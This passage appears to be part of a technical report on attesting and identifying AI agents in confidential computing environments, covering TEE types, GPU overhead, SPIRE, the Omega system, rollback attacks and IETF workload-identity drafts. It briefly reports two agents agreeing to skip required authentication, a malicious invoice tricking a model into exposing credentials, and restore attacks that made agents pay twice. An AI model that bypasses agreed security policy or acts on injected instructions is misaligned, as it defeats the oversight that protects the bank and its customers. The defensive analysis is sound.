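Forough and colleagues compare the main types of TEE and find that none is best overall. The choice depends largely on how much of the agent has to be inside the TEE and whether the agent needs a GPU.

| Technology | What it protects | GPU coverage | Fit for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of a program; the smallest boundary | None of its own | A small core that holds keys; awkward for a whole agent |
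| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Works with a confidential NVIDIA GPU | Existing agent software, with few changes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Works with a confidential NVIDIA GPU | Separate agents; virtual machines cannot share protected memory |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | Research prototypes cover some accelerators | Newer Arm servers and devices; few production systems |
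| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | GPU memory and execution | Built in | Agents that run large models; also needs a protected processor |

The platform does little to separate the programs inside a confidential virtual machine. If the invoice agent's payment core shares a virtual machine with the part that runs the model, a flaw in the model software could expose the signing key. The agent company could put the core in an SGX enclave or a second virtual machine, but that would add another set of evidence to check.

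Arm CCA has an advantage when several agents need the same model, though this matters little to a company with one invoice agent. Forough and colleagues report a prototype in which two realms shared one language model, reducing total memory use by 16.6–28.3%. SEV-SNP cannot do this without hardware changes, because it encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different key.

### What confidential GPUs cost in speed

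For NVIDIA's H100, Forough and colleagues cite throughput losses of 4–8%. Measurements on the later B200 and B300 vary much more, depending on the software and the workload. These all used Intel TDX on the processor side:

| Test | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four B200s, tuned software, June 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software, June 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8–3.6% |
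| One B200, standard software, June 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| B300, low fixed request rate, May 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.1% |
| B300, May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13.0% |
| B300, May 2026 | Gemma-4-26B | 27.6% |
| B300, tuned software, NVIDIA's own test (undated) | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran each test with and without protection on the same machine. The May figures come from Yin and Wang, who had the B300 for a limited time and ran each benchmark only once, so small differences between their results mean little. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but most results in its own table are lower.

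Nearly all the lost time goes on communication with the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One test with a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The extra time is then

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

on a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. The delay is roughly fixed, so it matters less when the GPU handles many requests in one step. Software can also bundle the commands and send them together. With several GPUs there is a second cost, for encrypting the traffic between them, which bundling doesn't reduce. It was the main reason that training on eight B200s ran 10–13% slower.

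Standard software can add to the slowdown by trying to overlap transfers that confidential mode forces to run one at a time. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost throughput on a B300 by turning off one scheduling option. The percentage loss can also be larger on faster GPUs, because computation speeds up but the encrypted transfers don't. With the same software, the loss was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

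Tests on older GPUs fit this pattern. On an H200, *EnclaveX* found that the penalty shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than without protection.

An invoice agent receives requests at a modest rate, so the GPT-OSS-120B test is probably the closest match. A restart may be more noticeable, because loading that model onto a confidential B300 took Yin and Wang 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they had adapted. If the agent calls a model elsewhere, its own machine doesn't need a GPU, and the model's provider takes on this overhead.

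### Who should run the verifier

Intel allows any party to verify TDX evidence and decide which checks to make. The bank could therefore run the verifier itself and trust only its own software and the chip makers' certificates. It would then have to keep up with firmware fixes, revocation lists and new products. Open-source software helps with some of this. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes how a customer can run a verifier called Trustee, which can also serve as the key service for an encrypted model. By default, though, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's own service.

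A chip maker's service is easier to use, and the bank has to trust the chip maker's hardware in any case. But the bank then also relies on the company to run the online service honestly and keep it available. Intel's signed tokens can list policies that the evidence failed to match, so the bank must check the signature and confirm that its own policy is among those that matched.

The cloud provider may offer verification as part of its platform. That makes sense for a customer who already trusts the provider and mainly wants to catch mistakes. But it defeats the bank's purpose, because a provider that wanted to read the agent's memory could also sign a false result. The agent company has a similar conflict of interest. An independent firm avoids both conflicts and could serve many small banks, but its signing key is one more that an attacker could steal.

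Spina and colleagues don't rank these choices. They ask only that each piece of evidence list the services between the chip and the relying party. For a bank that worries about its cloud provider, running the processor check itself and using NVIDIA's service for the GPU seems a reasonable compromise.

### How Cohere does it

Cohere uses nearly the same arrangement on AMD machines and a different one on Intel. Its Model Vault Encrypted service runs language models in confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Customers install a Cohere proxy on their own systems, and this program checks the service before sending it any data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the two methods.

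With AMD processors, the proxy follows the background-check model. It sends a new nonce whenever it fetches the service's encryption key, and checks the processor's evidence itself against AMD's certificates. It sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, the only outside verifier, then verifies the signature on the reply and applies the approved policy to both results.

With Intel, the service follows the passport model. It sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and receives a token that lasts a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the expiry time and the policy. The customer therefore has to trust Intel to run Trust Authority properly. Intel offers a further check, which provides evidence that Trust Authority's components ran unmodified inside SGX enclaves. This would help against a rogue employee at Trust Authority, but it still depends on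 Intel's hardware.

Cohere wrote the proxy and publishes the policies it applies. On AMD machines, the proxy installs a policy only if it has a valid signature tied to a public log, so Cohere cannot quietly give one customer a weaker policy. But a customer who never reads the policy or inspects the proxy still relies on Cohere's judgement about what to accept. Cohere partly addresses this reliance with open-source code and reproducible builds.

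Cohere's web application also displays a green shield beside each protected model, but the proxy's check is what protects the data. The company warns that the shield is only informational, because nothing ties it to the customer's actual connection.

### A platform policy for the invoice agent

The bank can write one platform policy and use it for every agent it deals with. Intel's verification tools separate the platform policy from the workload policy, so security staff can raise the minimum firmware version without changing the rules for each agent.

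Suppose the agent company runs its model on an AMD machine with one NVIDIA GPU, and the bank's minimum for the SEV-SNP firmware is version 24. The version numbers here are invented. The bank receives evidence from two machines:

| Check | Required | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor signature | Valid chain to AMD's root | Valid | Valid |
| Revocation | No withdrawn certificate, on a list fetched today | None | None |
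| Committed firmware | Version 24 or later | 24 | **23** |
| Firmware at launch | Version 24 or later | 24 | **23** |
| Other firmware and microcode | Each at or above its own minimum | Pass | Pass |
| Debugging and migration | Both off | Off | Off |
| Multithreading | Off | Off | Off |
| Memory alias check | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Virtual machine's firmware | On the approved list | Match | Match |
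| GPU | Genuine, approved firmware, debugging off, confidential mode on | Pass | Pass |
| Link to the GPU | Same challenge; report collected by measured software over the encrypted session | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Every check must pass | **Accept** | **Reject** |

Machine B is now running version 24. The provider installed it while the agent was running but hasn't committed it. A verifier that checked only the current version would have accepted the machine.

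To fix this, the provider must first commit the new firmware, which prevents a return to version 23. The launch version will still be 23, so the agent company must then restart the virtual machine and create a new signing key in case the old one leaked.

The bank also has to decide how quickly to raise its minimum after AMD releases a fix. Raising it the same day might rule out every machine the provider owns and leave the furniture maker's suppliers unpaid. The bank could allow two weeks for an ordinary fix and accept only small payments from unpatched machines in the meantime. If attackers are already using the flaw, it should stop payments from those machines at once.

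## Checking that the right agent was started on it

Machine A passed every check in the bank's platform policy, but anyone with an account at the cloud provider could have rented it. A thief could start his own payment program there, and his evidence would have a genuine signature and the same firmware versions. The verifier must also check the agent's measurements to learn which program is running.

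Forough and colleagues point out that evidence helps a relying party only if that party understands what it shows about both the machine and the code. Different people often check the two at different times. A firmware fix affects every customer of the cloud provider, while a new prompt for the invoice agent concerns only the furniture maker and its bank. The KVM Forum talk *Unifying Confidential Attestation* (2022) describes an arrangement that also divides the measuring between the hardware, which measures the firmware, the kernel and the initial file system, and a program in that file system, which measures everything else. The verifier can trust the later measurements only if it recognises the program that made them.

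The Confidential Containers project works this way. Its key service hands over secrets only after the evidence passes (Red Hat, 2026). *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) says the project binds deployed workloads to measurements. That seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that the project measures the guest operating system but not the container image. Probably the hardware measurement covers only the guest software, which then applies rules about which images may run. If so, the bank has to check those rules, because the hardware measurement would be the same for any image.

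### How SPIRE identifies a workload

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads and proving their names. SPIRE is the software most closely associated with it. A central SPIRE server keeps the list of names, and a small helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.)

An administrator first registers each name with a set of conditions. In an example by Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, a payment service gets its name only if it runs on an Amazon machine in a certain security group, in the Kubernetes namespace "payments", under a certain service account, and from a certain container image. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the check then has two stages. For the invoice agent on an Amazon machine, it would go like this:

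1. The helper starts and sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued to the machine. The server checks the document with Amazon.
2. The server sends the helper the names and conditions that apply to that machine.
3. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection.
4. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling. It then asks the kernel and the kubelet, the program that manages Kubernetes containers on that machine, about the process's user account, namespace and image.
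5. If the answers meet the conditions for a name, the helper gives the process that name and a short-lived credential.

The invoice agent doesn't need a password in step 3, so nobody has to install one beforehand. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out that the local connection is unauthenticated by design, so the helper can serve only workloads on its own machine.

The server relies on the helper for all of step 4, and the helper relies on the kernel and the kubelet. Anyone who controls those programs can make them return false information. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker with full administrator rights on a machine could obtain the identity of every workload there, though it had not seen this in a real attack. Vega adds that the helper generates the workloads' private keys itself, and that the helper did not verify the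 kubelet's identity unless administrators turned that check on.

An engineer with such rights at the agent company could therefore get the invoice agent's credential for his own program. The first stage also doesn't help a bank that distrusts its cloud provider, because the provider issues the document that identifies the machine.

Confidential virtual machines can improve both stages. The All Systems Go! talk *Removing Cloud Providers From the Zero Trust Equation* proposes identifying the machine by facts its processor has signed. Pontes and colleagues (2023) describe an extension of SPIRE that does this, in *Interoperable node integrity verification for confidential machines based on AMD SEV-SNP*. ControlPlane (2023) built a modified version of SPIRE in which an administrator can make a name conditional on the SEV-SNP measurement.

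For the second stage, the helper and the kernel it queries must run inside the confidential virtual machine, where the measurements can cover them. A helper outside couldn't inspect the process. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* gives a similar reason for attesting each of its isolated virtual machines separately. With the helper inside, the cloud provider can no longer falsify the answers in step 4. Someone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine still can, so the bank also needs to know that the measured system doesn't allow such access.

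If the virtual machine contains only the invoice agent, one measurement can identify both the system and the agent. *Dstack* (2025) describes a platform that records measurements of the application image and its key management system in one of Intel's run-time registers. The second stage matters again when several agents share a virtual machine.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

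Bodea and colleagues designed Omega for companies that run thousands of agents. They found that a confidential virtual machine for a single agent took about 18 seconds to boot, and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 on one host. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, each with its own confidential virtual machine, the median request waited 1.8 seconds before an agent could start on it. The slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as with ordinary containers.

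Omega puts the agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to protect the software that manages them:

- Level 0, the most privileged, contains a small monitor with a virtual TPM. It sets the memory permissions of the other levels.
- Level 1 contains the platform software, which starts agents, carries their messages, checks their actions against policies, and handles the disk and the GPU.
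- Level 2 contains the agents and the service that runs the language model.

The processor enforces permissions on each page of memory, so an agent at level 2 cannot read the platform software's memory. But all the agents are at level 2, so the platform software has to keep them apart by controlling which memory each one can address. A flaw in that software could expose every agent on the machine.

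The hardware measures the monitor at launch. The monitor holds reference values for the firmware and the platform software, and the boot stops if either differs. A user then attests the platform once:

1. The user sends a nonce.
2. Omega creates a new key pair and requests a report from AMD's security processor. The report includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report, and a hash of the new public key.
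3. The user checks both reports and the virtual TPM's measurements. The user and Omega then use their public keys to agree on a secret key, with which the user encrypts later requests.

After that, each request needs only a smaller report:

1. The user sends a task with a policy and a new nonce.
2. If this is the agent's first task, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and built-in policy from a registry. It measures each of them and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
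3. When the agent finishes, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It returns these measurements with the stored hashes and the nonce.

Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because each report adds only what is new. In their tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and result about 0.2 seconds. Repeating everything for 100 invoices would take

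100 × (8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2) = 2,570 seconds

or about 43 minutes. If Omega reuses the first three, it takes

8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 45.5 seconds.

For the invoice agent, the smaller report would link a payment to the exact invoice, policy, model and adapter behind it, which is much more useful in a dispute than a measurement from Monday morning. But Omega returns the report to whoever submitted the task, probably the furniture maker, so the bank would need its own way to get and check it.

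Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. They assumed an attacker who can read, change and drop any network message. Tamarin proved that a user who accepts the platform report shares a secret key with a genuine Omega system. It also proved that a result with a valid smaller report came from such a system, for that request and with the required components. The proof covers a model of the protocol, so it does not rule out bugs in the code. It also assumes that the chip makers' attestation works and that the connection to the registry is secure.

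### How well Omega performed

The Omega prototype ran on AMD processors with an NVIDIA H100. It started an agent in about a tenth of a second, 181 times as fast as starting a new confidential virtual machine, and used less than a tenth of the memory. On web tasks such as shopping and account management, agents took 5–20% less time per step than agents that each had a confidential virtual machine. They took 7% longer than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers, but those setups left the GPU unprotected. Messages between agents arrived three to seven times as fast because Omega passes them through shared memory.

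These figures come from a prototype that did not yet isolate the privilege levels from each other, and the tests ran without the measured boot. The task times also leave out the time spent computing measurements. Bodea and colleagues timed the switches between levels separately and estimated that these would add at most 0.03%. The full system would therefore probably be nearly as fast, but the tests didn't establish whether the levels would confine a malicious agent.

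Omega also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured once the system has validated it. If an attacker takes over an agent through a bug after the first task, later reports will still include the hash of the original code. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from timing or similar clues) and denial of service. Their design covers agents on one platform. Forough and colleagues list as an open problem how to attest chains of agents on different machines.

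When one agent has to check another, ordinary code should do the checking. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an experiment in which two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, although their policy required it. The researchers thought the language models had treated the policy as negotiable.

A single invoice agent that starts on Monday and runs all week doesn't need Omega, since an 18-second boot hardly matters. A company that runs agents for 2,000 customers would need at least four hosts to give each customer a confidential virtual machine, and perhaps many more because of the memory these machines use. It might reasonably use a system like Omega for the parts that run the model, and keep the small cores that sign payments in separate virtual machines.

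### Telling ten copies apart

Suppose the agent company has ten customers at the same bank and runs a copy of the invoice agent for each. All ten copies load the same files, so they have the same measurement. If the bank checked only the measurement, the copy that works for a bakery could request payments from the furniture maker's account.

Some services don't need to tell copies apart. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that summarises private messages inside confidential virtual machines. Any machine running the approved software can handle a request, and a load balancer chooses one without knowing who the user is, so an attacker cannot steer a particular person to a compromised machine. The system also keeps no messages after a session. The invoice agent does need to be told apart from other copies, because it acts for one customer and has to remember what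 it has paid.

A SPIFFE name usually identifies a role. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) notes that the name stays the same across restarts and deployments. An administrator could register a separate name for each of the ten copies, but SPIRE would still need a reliable way to tell the copies apart.

A key can provide one. Each copy creates a key pair inside the TEE when it starts, and puts a hash of the public key in the evidence. AMD and Intel both provide a field of 64 bytes for data that the software chooses, which the processor signs together with the measurements. If the agent also has to include a nonce and the GPU's report, it can hash them all together:

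field = H(nonce, public key, GPU report)

The bank recalculates the hash from the values it received. If the two hashes match, the private key belongs to a copy of the software with the measurements in the evidence. As long as the key never leaves that copy, the bank can recognise the copy by its signatures.

The bank can now distinguish copy 3 from copy 7, but it doesn't know which one works for the furniture maker. The agent company can put the customer's name, the account number and the payment limit in a file of launch parameters. The host supplies a hash of the file when it starts the virtual machine, and the processor includes the hash in a separate field of the evidence. The measured software must then hash the file it received and stop if the result differs from the hash in the evidence. Otherwise, the evidence could contain the hash of one file while the agent used another.

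The cloud provider controls the host, so it could start an eleventh copy with the furniture maker's parameters. That copy would follow the right rules and have its own key, but the bank would get requests to pay the same invoices from two genuine agents. The furniture maker could confirm which key is current, or a credential authority could do so when it issues the agent's credential. For payments, the bank should probably accept only one key per customer at a time.

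### Restarts, copies and restored states

If the invoice agent keeps its key only in memory, it loses the key when it restarts and has to create a new one and register it with the bank. It can instead save the key in encrypted form. *Dstack* encrypts application data with keys from a key management service, so the data can move to another machine. An agent that saved its key this way could keep its identity after a hardware failure. But the key service would then determine which machine counts as the same agent, and it would have to refuse a second copy while the first was still running.

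| Event | Measurement | Launch parameters | Key | Record of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy for another customer | Same | Different | Different | Its own |
| Restart | Same | Same | New, unless saved | Current, if stored safely |
| Second copy for the furniture maker | Same | Same | Different, unless the copies share saved data | May be missing or old |
| Two copies from one memory snapshot | Same | Same | Same | Same up to the snapshot |
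| Return to an earlier state | Same | Same | May be the same | Old |
| New version of the agent | Different | Same | New, unless saved | Current, if stored safely |

The measurement stays the same in most of these cases, including the dangerous ones. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments, can save an environment's memory and start several new environments from it (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Safe to Resume?*). If the saved memory contains a private key, every copy will have it. SEV-SNP and TDX prevent the host from copying a running machine in this way, but the software inside could still export its own state.

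Restoring an agent to an earlier state causes a different problem. Many agent systems save checkpoints so that they can continue after a crash. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from a set of files, scans them and records that they are clean. If the system then restores the old files but keeps the scan record, the agent may release the malware as safe. Both the files and the record are genuine, but they come from different points in the agent's history. Wu and colleagues therefore require "execution continuity", which means that the restored state, decisions and outside effects must together be consistent with a valid uninterrupted history. They demonstrated three attacks on real agent systems, including one that made a LangGraph agent pay twice.

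Restoring the agent doesn't undo its payments. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent sends $500 to Bob, who crashes it by returning a malformed receipt. The system restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends another $500. The bank would normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the agent has generated a new one, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

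Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, the language model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They also restored agents to a point just after a manager had approved a single action. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature, and failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

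As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose a log of actions that the agent cannot undo. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. It would return the old answer for a repeated request and block one with a different recipient. They had not built this, and acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or fall for an attack. The invoice agent has a simpler solution. Its payment core can calculate the reference number:

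reference = H(customer, supplier, invoice number, instalment)

A restored agent would then produce the same number for the same invoice, and the bank would reject the second payment. The core has to take these details from the purchase-order system or another reliable record, because a model might write the same invoice number in two different ways.

The agent also needs to notice when someone has given it an old disk. Encryption prevents the cloud provider from changing the disk unnoticed, but an old copy still decrypts. Omega therefore adds a number from a trusted counter, which can only go up, to every entry in an agent's long-term memory. If the disk ends at entry 412 and the counter is at 430, then 18 entries are missing and the agent should stop. The counter has to be somewhere the operator cannot reset it. The agent should also record each payment before sending it. Otherwise, a crash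 between sending and recording would leave a payment with no entry, and checking the counter would not reveal the gap.

Few systems seem to handle rollback well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back. It also warns that rolling back can repeat payments or restore withdrawn permissions.

### Genuine code with the wrong inputs

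An agent can have the right code and still start with the wrong configuration. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives an example from the Meta system above, which read a file of settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to load additional code, which could then have copied users' messages while the attestation remained valid. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and rejects the dangerous ones.

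Trail of Bits, a security company, found 28 problems before the feature launched, eight of them serious. In another case, the measurement omitted the tables that list the hardware for the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added fake devices to them and used those devices to access protected memory. Meta changed the boot software so that altering the tables also changes the measurement. The invoice agent's measured software likewise has to treat every outside setting as untrusted unless the evidence covers it. A payment limit in an ordinary settings file would be an obvious target.

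A swapped adapter is harder to notice if both adapters are on the approved list. The agent company might have one for invoices and another for employees' expense claims. If somebody loads the expense adapter into the invoice agent, every hash is still on the list, but the agent may misread invoices. Checking each component separately allows every combination of approved components, including some that nobody has tested. The bank should at least require the adapter that belongs to that agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* warns of a similar problem with tools, where two harmless tools may together let an agent send confidential data outside the company.

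Start-up scripts are another common gap. Many cloud services let a customer attach a script that a new machine runs when it first boots. The script reaches the machine through the provider's systems, so the provider could add a command that opens an administrator account. The agent company should remove this feature from the system image. If the company needs the feature, the machine must measure the script into a run-time register before running it.

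A configuration can also be validly signed but out of date. Suppose the furniture maker signed a policy in March with a limit of €50,000, then signed a new one in June that reduced the limit to €10,000. An operator could still start the agent with the March file, which has a valid signature and the higher limit. The bank can prevent this by requiring a minimum policy version, as it does for firmware.

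Trail of Bits recommends testing what happens when components misbehave or receive malicious inputs, and believes such tests would have found many of the problems in Meta's system. The bank could ask the agent company to start test copies, each with one change: a higher payment limit, the expense adapter, an added start-up script or a month-old disk. If any copy can still make a payment, the bank has found a gap that a thief could exploit.

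## Issuing an identity to the measured agent

Once the bank has closed such gaps, it knows which measurements to accept, but its list will soon be out of date. If the agent company corrects the way the payment core reads dates, the core's hash changes, and a bank that had granted access to the old hash would refuse the new version. The bank still intends to let the furniture maker's invoice agent pay suppliers up to €10,000 per invoice. It might review a rule like that once a year, while the measurements could change every week.

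The bank can instead grant access to a name and rely on a credential authority to check whether an agent's measurement is currently approved for that name. An agent that passes receives a credential containing the name.

### A stable name and a bound key

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, calls this approach Trustworthy Workload Identity. *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2025) defines the two properties it needs. The first is a stable identity, which stays the same when the software or hardware changes, including upgrades and returns to an earlier version, provided that the owner's policy allows the change. Without this stability, the bank would have to edit its rules after every patch. The second is a bound credential, which works only with a secret key that only an authorized workload can obtain, so someone who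 merely copies the credential can't use the agent's name.

Novak and colleagues define the workload as only the attested parts of the software and its configuration. So if nobody measures the invoice agent's prompt, the agent's name guarantees nothing about it.

The workload owner, the party that decides which versions are valid, writes a policy that maps measurements to names. Suppose an independent firm runs the credential authority. The policy for the name "identity-firm/furniture-maker/invoice-agent" might look like this:

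| Part of the evidence | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Payment core | Version 1.4 or 1.5 |
| Operating system image | March, April or May build |
| Processor | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, if it passes the bank's platform policy |
| Launch parameters | The furniture maker's account |
| Payment policy | Signed by the furniture maker, version 6 or later |

The two cores, three system images and two processors alone allow 12 combinations, each with different evidence. All 12 map to the same name, so the bank needs only one rule.

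Under the 2025 draft, credentials would describe workloads in business terms, such as "Payroll Application" or "Located in Germany", rather than by firmware version. Bank staff can understand these terms more easily, but can no longer use them to tell version 1.4 from 1.5. *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak et al., 2026) suggests using the credential's unique number to look up who built the software and who attested it. The bank could do this after a disputed payment.

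Whoever controls the mapping decides which program the bank is dealing with. The agent company is the natural owner, but it shouldn't control the mapping alone, for the same reason it shouldn't control the list of approved hashes. The authority should therefore require the furniture maker or an auditor to also sign every change.

### Four ways to get a credential

The agent needs a credential and the matching private key. The credential is public, so the agent can safely receive it even from software the cloud provider controls, but the key must stay secret. Novak and colleagues describe four mechanisms, which they label A to D.

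In mechanisms A, B and C, the agent creates its own key inside the TEE and includes proof that it holds the key in its evidence. They continue as follows:

- **A:** The agent sends its evidence to the verifier. If the evidence passes, the verifier works out the agent's name and asks the authority for a credential, which it returns to the agent with the attestation result.
- **B:** The verifier returns only the attestation result. The agent takes this to the authority, which works out the name and issues the credential.
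- **C:** The agent sends its evidence to the authority. The authority has the verifier check it, then issues the credential.

In Mechanism D, before the agent starts, the owner asks a key store, such as a tamper-resistant hardware module, to create a key pair and specifies which agents, identified by their measurements, may receive the private key. The authority issues a credential for the public key, and the owner passes the credential to the agent. When the agent starts, it obtains an attestation result from the verifier and presents it to the key store, which releases the private key.

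| Mechanism | Where the key is made | Who gives the agent its credential | Round trips at launch | Particular trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the agent's TEE | Verifier | 1 | The verifier must choose the right name |
| B | In the agent's TEE | Authority | 2 | The authority must reject old attestation results |
| C | In the agent's TEE | Authority | 1 | The authority must keep the evidence confidential |
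| D | In the key store | Owner | 2 | The key store must not leak or misuse the key |

All four depend on an honest verifier. A dishonest one could approve a thief's key in A, B or C, or persuade the key store to send the thief the agent's key in D.

Mechanism C seems best for the invoice agent because the private key never leaves the TEE and the authority can apply the latest list of versions when it issues the credential. Mechanism A takes one fewer round trip than B, but it needs a verifier that can request credentials. With D, the agent can restart while the authority is offline and keep the same key. But if the agent company starts a second copy, that copy gets the same key, and the bank cannot tell the two apart.

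### Services that know nothing of attestation

Some of the services an agent uses will accept only a particular kind of password or certificate. In their July 2026 draft, Novak and colleagues describe three modes for supplying these after a successful attestation:

- A key broker supplies an existing secret key. This can be the signing key for a certificate that the agent already has, or a secret it shares with the service.
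- A credential broker supplies an existing certificate together with its signing key.
- A credential authority issues a new certificate for a key the agent made, or a new bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

For example, the furniture maker's old accounting system might accept only a shared secret, so the invoice agent would need a key broker. The bank accepts certificates, so a credential authority can issue one to the agent.

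Both kinds of broker can give several copies of an agent the same private key, which the draft calls "unorthodox". The justification is that a busy service may suddenly need hundreds of new copies, and an outside credential authority could mistake that many requests for an attack or require a person to approve each one. A company with a single invoice agent doesn't have this problem.

Bearer tokens need more care than certificates. The broker can encrypt a token for delivery to the agent, but the agent has to send the service the token itself. If the service writes the token to a log, anyone who reads the log can use it until it expires.

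The service receives only an ordinary certificate, token or password, so it cannot tell whether somebody has skipped the attestation. If the agent company can still obtain the same certificate through its old procedure, an engineer can use that procedure to avoid attestation. The company therefore has to close the old procedure when it opens the new one.

### Releasing secrets only to attested code

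A broker has to deliver its secret through a machine that the operator controls. Suppose the broker checks the invoice agent's evidence and then sends the accounting system's password over an ordinary encrypted connection. That connection might end in a helper program outside the TEE, where the cloud provider could read the password.

The broker can prevent this by encrypting the secret with a key from inside the TEE:

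1. The agent creates a key pair in the TEE and keeps the private half there.
2. It puts the public half in its evidence, and the processor signs the evidence.
3. The broker checks the evidence against the release policy and encrypts the secret with that public key.
4. The agent decrypts the secret inside the TEE.

The helper program can relay the messages but cannot read the secret. If it substitutes its own public key, that key will not match the signed evidence.

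Novak and colleagues apply this to Enrollment over Secure Transport, an existing protocol for obtaining certificates. The program that contacts the server may be the hypervisor or other software outside the TEE, so they forbid the server from using that program's login to decide which secret to return. The existing protocol would also send private keys to that program, so they want to change it to encrypt the keys for the attested workload. They have not yet worked out all the details.

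The company Confidential AI uses attested key release to protect language models that run on a customer's own machines. In the example in its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a model's maker gives the customer an encrypted copy of the weights. A key broker, which also runs in a confidential virtual machine, releases the decryption key only to the approved program with the approved command-line arguments. The arguments matter because a debugging option could make the program save the decrypted weights to disk.

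Key release controls which program gets the secret, but not what the program does with it. If the approved version has a bug that copies the secret into an error message, the broker will still release the secret.

### The IETF's guidance for agents

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an AI agent as a workload and recommend existing standards instead of new protocols. The draft's status page shows that the IETF's working group on workload identity in multi-system environments (WIMSE) had adopted it by September 2026, and the work continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved a standard. According to the IETF's published notes from a July meeting, most of those who gave an opinion supported the draft, but one participant objected that it conflated definitions.

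The July version requires every agent to have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name, and a credential that ties the identifier to a key. Credentials must have an expiry time, and the document recommends making them short-lived. It also advises against using static API keys to identify agents, because they are hard to replace and work for anyone who copies them. Services are starting to offer alternatives. In a June chat log from the IETF (2026), Kasselman welcomed announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that workloads can use their own identities to access language models. An invoice agent that calls an outside model might therefore not need to store an API key.

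*WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines two formats for the credential, a token and a certificate. Each contains one identifier and the workload's public key. Whoever presents the token must prove possession of the matching private key, so a thief cannot use a copied token without that key. The draft suggests refreshing tokens every few hours, and its example token is valid for one hour.

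Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, adapts the guidance to platforms that host many agents for each customer, and proposes identifiers that the platform never reassigns. Otherwise, if the furniture maker dropped its invoice agent and the platform reused the name for a new agent, the new agent could inherit any access the bank had forgotten to remove.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. A malicious invoice could otherwise trick the model into revealing or using them. Yaron Sheffer had requested this rule in a June review of the draft. Bu (2026), replying on the group's mailing list, recommended putting the keys in a separate component that can refuse the model's requests. The invoice agent's payment core is such a component. This rule is still needed with attestation, because a TEE shields the key from the operator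 but not from a model that has the key in its input.

### Should attestation be optional?

The draft guidance treats attestation as one of several signals an authority may consider before issuing a credential, and it doesn't require any particular one. Other signals include records of how the software was built, information from the hosting platform, and the operator's assertions. One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a high-risk agent may need several. The results can affect which name the agent gets and how long its credential lasts.

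The March version (IETF, 2026) gave attestation its own layer and described it as the "identity-proofing mechanism for AI agents". By July, the discussion of attestation had moved into the layer on issuing credentials. The change was mainly in emphasis, since the March version already left the choice of mechanism open and counted an operator's assertion as a possible form of attestation.

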